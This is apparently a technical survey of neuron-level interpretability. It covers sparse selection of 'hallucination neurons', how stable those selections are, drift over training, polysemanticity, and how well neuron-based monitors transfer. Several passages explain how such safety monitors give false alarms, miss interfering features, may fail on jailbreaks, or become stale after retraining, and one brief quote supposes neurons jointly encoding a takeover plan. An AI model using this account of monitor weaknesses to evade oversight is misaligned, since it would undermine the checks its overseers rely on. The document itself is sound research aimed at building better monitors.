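Now suppose that B's activations are 1% larger than A's in this sample. A weight of 1.98 on B has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A, so the L1 penalty is lowest when the classifier uses B alone. If A's activations are 1% larger in the next sample, the classifier uses A alone. With an L2 penalty, the 1% difference in the first sample only changes the weights from 1 on each neuron to 0.99 on A and 1.00 on B.

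Real neurons aren't exact copies, but *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves a similar result for near-copies in the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Given two variables that each equal a hidden signal plus a little noise, the lasso tends to select one of them, each with equal probability, and then adds a weaker independent variable before the other near-copy. The classifier for hallucination neurons uses the same penalty but with logistic regression, so the proof doesn't cover it directly.

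Counting how often each neuron appears when the selection is repeated is therefore misleading. If ten neurons carry a signal equally well, each will appear in about a tenth of the repetitions, even if every repetition includes one of them. In a simulation by Faletto and Bien, each of ten near-copies of an important signal was selected less often than many weaker signals, although any of the copies would have predicted better. To correct for this, they group correlated variables first, count how often the lasso selects at least one member of each group, and use a weighted average of the group for prediction. A monitor could likewise use a group's average instead of a single neuron.

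Another remedy, the elastic net, combines the two penalties. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) explains that the elastic net tends to select strongly correlated variables together and give them similar weights.

An independent replication of the hallucination-neuron search on Gemma 3 4B shows how much a neuron's rank can depend on the penalty. *Neuron 4288*, an informal project page, examines the neuron with the largest weight, which is 1.65 times the runner-up's. This neuron dropped out of the selection when the penalty was about three times as strong. It ranked fifth with a penalty a third as strong and eleventh with a penalty a tenth as strong. By itself it detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.590, while another neuron reached 0.703. Its strongest correlation with any other neuron examined was 0.492, so many loosely related neurons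 may share the signal, rather than two near-copies.

### Five diagnostics for hallucination neurons

Cavus and colleagues proposed five checks for claims about small groups of neurons and applied them to hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. As in the original study, they used only questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. A program marked a response as right if it contained the correct answer. It counted refusals as wrong, whereas the original study excluded admissions of ignorance, so the resulting detectors may partly respond to refusals.

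| Questions | Gemma 3 4B, neurons | AUROC | MedGemma 4B, neurons | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
| Typed into a search engine (NQ-Open) | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

Detection therefore replicated, though only weakly on search-engine questions. Cavus and colleagues report larger gains than the original study, but they measure gains against an AUROC of 0.5, while the original study measured them against the accuracy of random neurons. On trivia, their balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, was 71.2% for Gemma 3 4B, compared with 76.9% in the original study.

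The number of neurons selected varies more than detection quality. The original study selected about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. The independent replication, summarised in *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, selected 38 and had an AUROC of 0.843. Cavus and colleagues selected nine in one run and ten in another, with AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.820. They used a different labelling method, which may explain the shorter lists. The number of "hallucination neurons" reported for a model therefore depends on the procedure as much as on the model.

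Three of the diagnostics examine a selection within one set of questions. The results below are for Gemma 3 4B, and the trivia row uses the run with ten neurons.

| Questions | Neurons | With a close correlate outside the selection | Average overlap between resamples | Also selected with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
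| Search engine | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Level that raises concern | | more than about 30% | below 0.7 | below 50% |

The levels in the last row are rules of thumb, as Cavus and colleagues acknowledge.

#### Correlation

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 have a close correlate, which is another neuron whose score correlates with theirs above 0.7 or below −0.7. Chance doesn't explain this, because with a thousand examples and normally distributed scores, the largest of 348,160 chance correlations would be only about 0.16. But the contribution score divides by the length of the layer's MLP output, which can make the scores of neurons in the same layer rise and fall together. Cavus and colleagues also don't report how many unselected neurons have close correlates, so the result doesn't show that the classifier favours neurons from correlated groups.

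A correlation of 0.7 means two neurons share about half their variance, and the shared half may not be the part that predicts wrong answers. Replacing each selected neuron with the neuron most correlated with it and measuring the AUROC again would test this directly.

#### Resampling

The overlap column shows the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The trivia result of 0.47 means that two lists of ten typically share six or seven neurons. This is far more than random lists would share, but about a third of each list changes.

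The test probably overstates stability. Cavus and colleagues fitted the classifier to five bootstrap samples drawn with replacement from the same training data. About 63% of the examples in one sample also appear in any other, whereas someone repeating the study would start with new questions. On the other hand, the test compares individual neurons, so replacing one neuron with a near-copy counts as a complete change.

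#### Sparse and dense rankings

For the last column, Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier with an L2 penalty and selected the same number of top-ranked neurons. These included at most a quarter of the original selection. Correlated neurons would produce this result. If ten nearly identical neurons share a weight of 2 equally, each gets 0.2 and ranks below an independent neuron with a weight of 0.5, even though the group matters more. The low overlap therefore suggests correlation, but it doesn't show that either ranking chose uninformative neurons.

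#### Intervention

Cavus and colleagues then set the selected neurons to zero or doubled their activations, and compared the effect with that of intervening on random neurons from the same layers. Each condition used 500 questions and five random seeds. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | MedGemma 4B, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6% | 48.6% |
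| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Silencing the neurons slightly lowered accuracy in both models, whereas it should have raised accuracy if the neurons caused wrong answers. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy. On trivia, silencing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected ones. On biomedical questions, silencing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as silencing the selected ones did, and in the opposite direction.

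Cavus and colleagues take the results to confirm that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. Their significance tests don't establish this, because they compare silencing the selected neurons with making no change, rather than with silencing random neurons. The printed figures for random neurons also have no measure of spread. Cavus and colleagues suggest that the effects are small because their labels were stricter and their lists shorter than in the original study. They also note that they didn't test other abilities, so the intervention may have damaged the model in general.

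The sign of the classifier's weights may matter too. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, whereas the original study kept only those with positive weights. Their lists may therefore include neurons that are more active before right answers, and silencing those could lower accuracy.

The evidence for an effect on compliance is better. In the independent replication, the model answered 1,000 questions with a context that could contradict established knowledge. Scaling up the 38 selected neurons made it follow the context more often, by 2.09 percentage points per unit of the scaling factor. Scaling random sets of 38 neurons had an average effect of only 0.02 points. However, the outcome was the same at every scaling factor for 86.2% of the questions.

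#### Other questions and another model

The fifth diagnostic repeats the selection on different data. In Gemma 3 4B, the trivia and biomedical lists share four neurons, the trivia and search-engine lists share one, and the biomedical and search-engine lists share none. Gemma's trivia list and MedGemma's biomedical list share three. Random lists of this size would almost never share any neurons, but this is a weak baseline because many of the 348,160 neurons probably vary too little on these questions for any classifier to select them.

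One neuron, 4146 in layer 16, appears in Gemma's trivia and biomedical lists and in MedGemma's biomedical list. Cavus and colleagues propose ablating it on its own but haven't done so. Overall, they think the classifier finds part of a larger correlated structure that carries information about wrong answers.

### Selections that change less

Some selections are more stable. *NeST* (2026) uses logistic regression to select neurons associated with safety. When it repeated the training with different random seeds, the lists of selected neurons had an average Jaccard similarity of 76.8%, ranging from 63.3% to 90.5% across models. Lists from two different sets of harmful prompts overlapped by more than 90% for most models.

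Rankings based on averages can also be stable, given enough prompts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, score each neuron by how consistently it contributes to its layer's output in the direction of that output, averaging over many prompts and subtracting an allowance for uncertainty. The top 1% of MLP neurons selected from ten prompts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58 with those selected from the full data. The similarity rose to 0.82 with 100 prompts and 0.92 with 300. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples were part of the full data.

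Such a ranking avoids the arbitrary choice between two nearly identical neurons because both can rank highly. But it produces much longer lists, and a stable list can still consist of neurons that are active on almost any text.

### Turning a reading into a measurement

The five diagnostics test a selection after someone has made it. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) starts earlier, with the choice of prompts. Wilam argues that a reading of neurons is a measurement only if the researcher states which population of prompts it describes, how much it varies across new samples from that population, and what evidence shows that it reflects the model rather than the prompts or the arithmetic. Comparisons between training stages also require stating the smallest change the method can detect.

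Wilam demonstrates this with OpenCoder-1.5B, an open code model with 147,456 neurons, and 188 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop and the function `len`. A program generates three sets of prompts, varying names, nesting and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 real Python files. Set A contains the construct in its normal role, as in `for x in range(n):`. Set B contains the same word in another role, for example in a comment. Set C is ordinary code and provides the baseline.

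At the position of the word, the method expresses each activation $x$ in units of the neuron's usual variation, then subtracts the average for set B from the average for set A:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}, \qquad \text{profile} = \bar z_A - \bar z_B$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's average and standard deviation in set C at the same kind of position. Wilam distinguishes 20 kinds of position, based on the token's type and which fifth of the prompt it is in. If a neuron averages 5 in set A and 3 in set B, the difference is 4 standard deviations when $\sigma_0$ is 0.5 but 0.2 when $\sigma_0$ is 10. The 5% of neurons with the highest values, 7,373 in total, are the construct's carriers.

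The choice of baseline affects which neurons are selected. When Wilam used fewer kinds of position in the baseline, the new lists typically shared only 73% to 87% of their neurons with the original ones.

#### New prompts and new proportions

Wilam generated sets A and B twice. The two profiles of a construct had a median cosine similarity of 0.986, and their lists of carriers shared about 84% of their neurons (a Jaccard similarity of 0.72), compared with 5% for random lists. About one carrier in six changes even when two profiles are almost identical, because many neurons lie close to the cut-off. The true variation is probably larger, since both draws used the same eight basic code structures for each construct.

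Changing the proportions of different kinds of prompt moved the profile 2.34 times as far as drawing new prompts did, and only four of the 188 constructs moved less than they did between draws. For NEAT, choosing neurons again with 20 other competition problems would therefore be a fairly mild test. A different mix of subjects or difficulty levels could change the selection more.

The carriers, the neurons that respond most, also depend on a word's role. The word `for` introduces a loop in `for x in items:` and forms part of a single expression, called a comprehension, in `[x for x in items]`. The carriers for these two uses overlap by only 25% to 27%. Two draws of the loop prompts overlap by 87%, so noise doesn't explain the difference. The token matters too. The model has separate tokens for an indented `for` and one at the start of a line, and their carriers overlap by 49% even though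 both introduce a loop.

#### Controls

To check that the method doesn't create a profile out of noise, Wilam shuffled the labels of sets A and B and repeated the calculation. For the 31 constructs tested, the real profile was typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. The smallest ratio was 7.2.

Wilam also ran the method on a version of the model with random weights. The lists of carriers still overlapped by about 28% between draws, well above the 5% expected by chance. This model had learned nothing about Python, so the extra overlap must come from the prompts and the model's architecture. The method can therefore select some of the same neurons repeatedly even if they have no learned function.

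A final control tests whether the carriers affect predictions. For 16 constructs, the prompts include places where the grammar determines or strongly constrains the next token, such as the colon at the end of `for x in items:`. Setting the carriers to zero raised the loss at these places by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random sets of the same size, which corresponds to a probability about a third lower for the correct token. The effect was larger than the random average for 14 of the 16.

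The evidence was weaker for individual constructs. Only eight of the 16 carrier sets did more damage than any of 320 random sets. A few random sets did a lot of damage because they happened to include crucial neurons, so a control with only a handful of random sets can be misleading.

For eight compound statements, including `for` and `with`, the prompts in sets A and B differ in which other constructs they contain. Correcting this difference for `with` moved its profile 5.5 times as far as drawing new prompts did. Wilam tested only one model on generated Python, where a parser can identify a construct and its exact position. Researchers who study wrong answers or the end of reasoning would have to define the equivalent of set B themselves, for instance by pairing each wrong answer with a correct answer to a similar question.

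### Neurons change during training

A selection describes a model at one stage of its training. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) applies the same method to 35 saved versions of OpenCoder-1.5B, from 4 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. The loss at the places the grammar constrains had mostly stopped falling after 84 billion tokens, 4% of the training, but the carriers of all 169 constructs studied were still changing at the end of training.

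Only 14% of the neurons that were carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end of training. Removing the old carriers from the final model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons did, but the 95% interval (−0.01 to 0.42) includes zero, so the old list was not clearly better than a random one. Removing the current carriers had an effect of 0.40 nats.

The changes aren't completely random, since 57% of the neurons that left a construct's list later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were outside the list at the same time. But the list as a whole never returned to an earlier state. Wilam's best-supported explanation is that many different sets of neurons can perform the same function and that training moves between them. This fits the evidence that neurons in finished models can replace one another.

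Wilam also checked whether the method could detect that the lists had stopped changing. In simulated data, it detected a sudden stop 99% of the time, but it couldn't detect a gradual one that began at 1 trillion tokens or later. Linear probes distinguished sets A and B almost perfectly at each trained stage tested. These probes were trained separately at each stage, so their accuracy doesn't show that a probe from an earlier stage would keep working.

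The selected neurons change more in some other models and less in others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used log-probability increase to find the top 1% of neurons for 906 facts in *Deconstructing Pre-training*. In OLMo-7B, the Jaccard similarity between the neurons selected in consecutive saved versions peaked at 10.2% and then fell to 4.9%. In OLMoE, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, it rose to 44.2%. The two models also had different training data, so architecture alone may not explain the difference.

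Yao, Boguraev and colleagues found a much more stable group of neurons in Pythia 1B in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs, then kept the smallest group that passed tests of necessity and sufficiency. Eighteen of the 21 neurons in this group at step 18,000 were still in it at step 143,000, the end of training. The attention heads that carried the information to the verb did change, even though the model had learned the task by step 2,000.

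Selecting neurons for their effect may therefore give more stable lists than selecting them for their response. The selection method can't be the whole explanation, since Wang, Li and colleagues also used an estimate of effect and found rapid change in OLMo-7B. The studies also differ in group size, tasks and models.

Drift doesn't affect a monitor while the model's weights stay fixed, but it becomes a risk when a developer trains the model further and keeps the old list of neurons. These studies cover pretraining, and fine-tuning may change the neurons less. In Wilam's data, the carriers changed more slowly when the learning rate fell, although the training data changed at the same time.

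### A checklist for a selection

A claim that neurons detect a behaviour needs fewer checks than a claim that the behaviour depends on them.

| Check | What to do | Claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | State the kinds of prompt, their proportions and the token position | Both |
| Baseline | Compare each neuron with its usual activity at the same kind of position | Both |
| Shuffled labels | Repeat the whole selection with shuffled labels and test it on new cases | Both |
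| Further training | Test the old list on the new model, and select again if it fails | Both |
| New draw | Select again from new prompts of the same kinds, and count overlap by group as well as by neuron | Localisation |
| Settings | Vary the mix of prompts, their number and the strength of the penalty | Localisation |
| Substitutes | Replace each neuron with its closest correlate and measure detection again | Localisation |
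| Ablation | Predict the direction of the effect, then compare it directly with many random sets of the same size from the same layers | Localisation |
| Side effects | Measure unrelated abilities during the ablation | Localisation |

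## What a neuron's activation stands for

A selection of neurons can pass all of these checks and still mislead as a monitor, because something other than the behaviour may also activate them. For years, most interpretability researchers thought this problem made single neurons not worth reading. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early, and others disputed how much the new evidence shows.

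### The argument from superposition

The usual argument against single neurons is that a language model may have too few of them. The model has to keep track of people, places, idioms, grammatical patterns, programming conventions and much else, each of which researchers call a feature. If there are more features than neurons, the features can't each have their own, so the model has to represent them as overlapping patterns across several neurons. This is called superposition. A neuron that belongs to several patterns is polysemantic, so its activation doesn't show which feature is present.

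Overlap needn't harm the model much. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, and two random directions in 10,240 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in magnitude. The layer therefore has room for many more than 10,240 patterns that barely overlap. Most features are also rare, so few are present at the same token. Later layers can usually distinguish the features present because they combine the activations of many neurons, but a monitor that reads one neuron can't distinguish them.

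Suppose feature F means the model has solved the problem and feature G means it is writing a list. A neuron's activation is 2 when only F is present, 3 when only G is present, 5 when both are present and 0 when neither is. Of 1,000 tokens, 100 have F alone, 100 have G alone, 10 have both and 790 have neither.

| Threshold | Tokens with F that the monitor flags, out of 110 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
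| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |

Any threshold that catches most of the tokens with F also flags every token that has only G. The AUROC is still 0.90 because the 790 tokens with neither feature are easy to rank below the rest.

However, overlap doesn't always make a neuron ambiguous. If G added 0.1 to the neuron's activation instead of 3, the two patterns would still overlap, but a threshold of 1 would separate them perfectly. The argument against reading single neurons therefore depends on how strongly unrelated features activate the same neuron, which researchers have to measure.

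It's also possible that MLP neurons have little superposition. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models probably compress features in the residual stream, where the need is much greater, but not in the neurons. Superposition in both would cause too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. That count is evidence against superposition only if the method finds nearly all the components.

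### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most. Suppose a neuron is tested on a million passages, and its activation is about 9 on 100 passages about baseball and about 2 on 20,000 passages about other subjects. The top 20 passages are all about baseball, so the neuron looks like a baseball detector. But a monitor with a threshold of 1.5 would flag 20,100 passages, and 99.5% of them would be about something else.

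In a collection without sports, the top passages would suggest a different meaning. In this interpretability illusion, the neuron seems to have a single meaning, but that meaning depends on which texts someone examined. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) credits Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) with the observation that explanations change with the dataset, and lists it among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

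A neuron's weaker activations may still be related to its strongest ones. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic. It responds more weakly to stories of other voyages and to texts about steam engines and other technology of the time. A monitor for mentions of the Titanic would need a high threshold, but its false alarms would make sense to someone investigating them.

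Weak activations also seem to affect the model less. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, so each layer has many small MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen MLPs to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

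Even these strong activations aren't rare. If a monitor reads a neuron at every token of a 3,000-token solution, and the solution resembles the text used to set the percentiles, about 180 of the activations will fall in the two extremes. NEAT can also act on much weaker activations because its size threshold is low.

The result from one model may not hold for others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed about 7.8% of the neurons in its chosen MLPs, whereas the Gemma 3 models, which aren't mixtures of experts, needed from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. The largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has so many more in total. Someone trying to explain a whole prediction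 would therefore have more active neurons to examine in a larger model, even though a smaller share of its neurons matters.

### Written descriptions of neurons

If a short description could accurately predict when a neuron is active, researchers could use it to check what a monitor measures. Early results were poor. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated, from 0 to 14, how well they could interpret the neurons of a small one-layer model, and Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0. In an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

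Later methods generate many descriptions of a neuron and keep the one that best predicts its activations. Arora and colleagues used descriptions produced this way for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model had proposed 20 descriptions of each neuron, and a second model had predicted the neuron's activations from each description.

Tigges and colleagues went further and used AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

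- A language model used a description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the ablated neuron's activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. If an ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and a replacement could undo at most 0.08 of this, 73% would be about 0.058.
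- An agent wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The repair test is the most informative about a neuron's function because it checks whether the description captures enough of the neuron's behaviour to preserve its effect on predictions, but it covers only strong activations. The 95% figure comes from a fairly easy test, since random text will rarely contain near misses. For example, an early-exit monitor has to distinguish a finished solution from a solution with only one part finished, and both look very different from random text.

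The choice of texts affects the other tests too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used and suggests testing more unusual ones, such as jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that predicts a neuron's activity in ordinary documents may fail on jailbreaks, where its accuracy matters most for safety monitoring.

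Descriptions can also be too coarse. Wilam found that loops and comprehensions mostly activate different neurons, a difference that the description "responds to the word `for`" would hide.

#### When a neuron is active and what it adds

A neuron that is active in unrelated contexts may still have the same effect in all of them. In an example from Shone and Dunlap, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the token "John" through negative activations, both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at the prompts would call the neuron polysemantic. Its automated description, which covers when the neuron is active, doesn't mention "John".

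Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence against one form of polysemanticity, but it doesn't rule out the kind that causes false alarms. The "John" neuron adds one concept, yet a monitor that used this neuron to detect religious text would also flag discussions of password cracking.

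Exit neurons may be ambiguous in the same way. They all promote the end-of-thinking token, but they could be active for many reasons, including some unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### The case that neurons are "already clean"

Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that first made them give up on neurons. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. Its best-known polysemantic neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

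In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the model was storing the car feature in superposition for later neurons to read. Cammarata has since re-examined the circuit and found no later neuron that reads this combination of dog neurons, and doesn't know of any other published circuit of the same kind.

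Cammarata blames architectural problems and poor tools for most of InceptionV1's apparent disorder. In the original model, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture that kept the model's size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

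Cammarata proposes that neurons that still seem to have several meanings acquire related meanings during training, one from another, and calls this recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron, in an example Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, responded to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too.

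Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a gated neuron's positive and negative activations count separately. The audit is preliminary, and Cammarata says the percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

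As Mowshowitz points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures do not show how much the interpretable share has risen. The 1.7% comes from GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and from a different procedure. For a closer comparison, the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% had one main meaning. Random sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is how much of the increase from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and how much from a looser standard for what counts as one meaning.

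Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he says several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. A general enough phrase can fit almost any list of examples, so finding one after looking at the list is weaker evidence than finding one that predicts new examples. "V shapes" does this to some extent, since it explains why cat faces and flames activate the neuron and rounded shapes don't.

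For a monitor, a neuron's label matters less than whether its activation distinguishes the cases the monitor has to tell apart. If the cat-and-car neuron really detects V shapes, it has a single meaning, but a monitor that uses it to find cats will still flag cars. A neuron that detects the end of a step could also have a clear meaning and still be a poor indicator that the whole solution has ended.

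### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders hoping that learned features would have clearer meanings than neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) supports this for the early layers of that image model, where sparse autoencoders separated some polysemantic neurons into features with more specific meanings. But separating a neuron's responses doesn't by itself show that they were unrelated. An autoencoder with a large enough dictionary might also split a neuron that detects V shapes into one feature for cats and another for cars. Results on images also may not carry over to language models.

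Arora and colleagues also used the choice between singular and plural verbs to compare neurons with learned features. They call a selected set of units a circuit $C$ and measure its faithfulness as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the correct verb's logit lead in the full model, $m(C)$ is its lead when every unit outside the circuit is set to its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its lead when every unit in the model is set to its average value. If these leads are 4, 3.6 and 0, faithfulness is 0.9.

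When the researchers chose units with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. When they used RelP, the difference disappeared. The features had one advantage, because the researchers let circuits include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a unit. With unpaired sentences, circuits of neurons could be considerably smaller than circuits of the other units.

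This is strong evidence that a small set of neurons can account for a model's behaviour on a narrow task as well as learned features can. It doesn't show whether each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron that helps choose a plural verb in these four types of sentence may do something quite different in a poem or a computer program.

#### The "say a capital" neuron

The neuron that could switch the model's answer from Austin to Texas belongs to a larger circuit. For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling the activations of any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals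 of other states.

The Austin-to-Texas neuron has the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group. According to its description, it responds to the word "is" in references to state capitals. Like the "John" neuron, it works through negative activations. Its effect was consistent across most of the 50 questions, but all 50 asked about state capitals. Using it as a monitor would also require measuring how often it is active in other texts, such as discussions of national capitals or of money.

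The group names fit the question about Dallas better than they fit the individual neurons. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". In this question, the second neuron helps the model say "Austin", but its activation in another text wouldn't mean Austin was the likely answer. The manual selection also favoured neurons that are easy to interpret, and left 234 of the 257 outside the six groups.

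### What a small group adds

Reading several neurons together can remove an ambiguity that no single neuron can resolve. Suppose a second neuron has an activation of 3 when only F is present, 1 when only G is present, 4 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations of the first and second neurons, the score

$$s = 3a_2 - a_1$$

is 7 whenever F is present and 0 whenever it isn't. G has no effect on the score, because its contributions cancel.

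Another feature, H, raises the first neuron's activation by 1 and the second's by 3. H alone gives a score of 8, so the monitor would wrongly report F. No weighting of these two neurons can cancel both G and H, but a third neuron with a sufficiently different response would make this possible. Each further neuron can allow the monitor to cancel one more interfering feature.

Finding suitable weights requires calibration examples that contain the interfering features. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers that could use only $k$ neurons and varied $k$ to study how many neurons a feature involves. A monitor's developer could use the same method to test whether adding neurons removes false alarms. But if the interfering feature G never appears in the training examples, training does not favour weights that cancel it.

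NEAT doesn't learn such weights. In the two-neuron example, its reference pattern for F would be (2, 3). G alone gives (3, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.79 to the reference and a relative size of 0.88. Both are above NEAT's thresholds, so it would end the reasoning even though the model hadn't solved the problem.

A larger group can give some protection without learned weights if unrelated causes activate only a few of its neurons at a time. Suppose ten neurons have equal reference values, and each is active at its reference strength for some unrelated reason at 5% of tokens. A monitor that reads one neuron would fire wrongly at 5% of tokens. When $m$ of the ten neurons are active and the rest are at zero, the group's similarity is $\sqrt{m/10}$, so at least four have to be active to exceed NEAT's exit threshold of 0.6. If the unrelated causes are independent, this happens at about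 0.1% of tokens, or about three times in a 3,000-token solution. If the same unrelated cause activates all ten neurons, the group fires wrongly as often as a single neuron would.

Exit neurons may well share such causes. The results in *SyncThink* suggest that many of them might become active together whenever the model finishes part of a problem. If so, adding more of these neurons would not help the monitor distinguish a partly finished problem from a finished one. Partly finished solutions would be more useful for calibration than random text.

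A combination of neurons may also have a meaning that none of their separate descriptions mentions, and an auditor who approved each neuron separately would miss it. The Hindustan Times article reports Nanda's concern that researchers may understand only part of what a neuron does. Nanda's example is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

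Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested how well neurons detect harmful text without a classifier trained on them. They chose neurons in open models using the texts that activate them most, their automated descriptions and the concepts they add to the residual stream. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Interpretable neurons can therefore be a useful first monitor until there are labelled examples for training a classifier.

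## Whether a monitor works outside its calibration data

Researchers usually calibrate a monitor on one or two sets of questions. Once deployed, it will run on other subjects, other kinds of request and eventually a newer version of the model. Its neurons may then stop separating right answers from wrong ones, or they may still separate them but at scores that require a different threshold.

### Six sets of questions

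Vaddi and Vaddi tested how well hallucination neurons transfer between subjects. They gave five open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 1,000 questions from each of six sets: general trivia, legal rulings, the sentiment of financial statements, school science, everyday moral judgements and security flaws in code. For each model and set, they trained a sparse classifier on the neurons' contribution scores, then tested it on all six sets. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the five models.

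| Trained on | Trivia | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
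| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The average is 0.783 within a set and 0.563 across sets. The gap appears in every model, ranging from 0.160 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. Code contributes little to the gap, because even the classifiers trained on code barely work on code. Without code, the averages are 0.823 within a set and 0.590 across sets.

Results for single models are much less certain than these averages. The test sets had between 26 and 264 answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on financial statements, the paper gives a within-set AUROC of 0.890 in one analysis and 0.662 in another, although the two analyses have almost the same average across all 30 within-set results (0.783 and 0.793).

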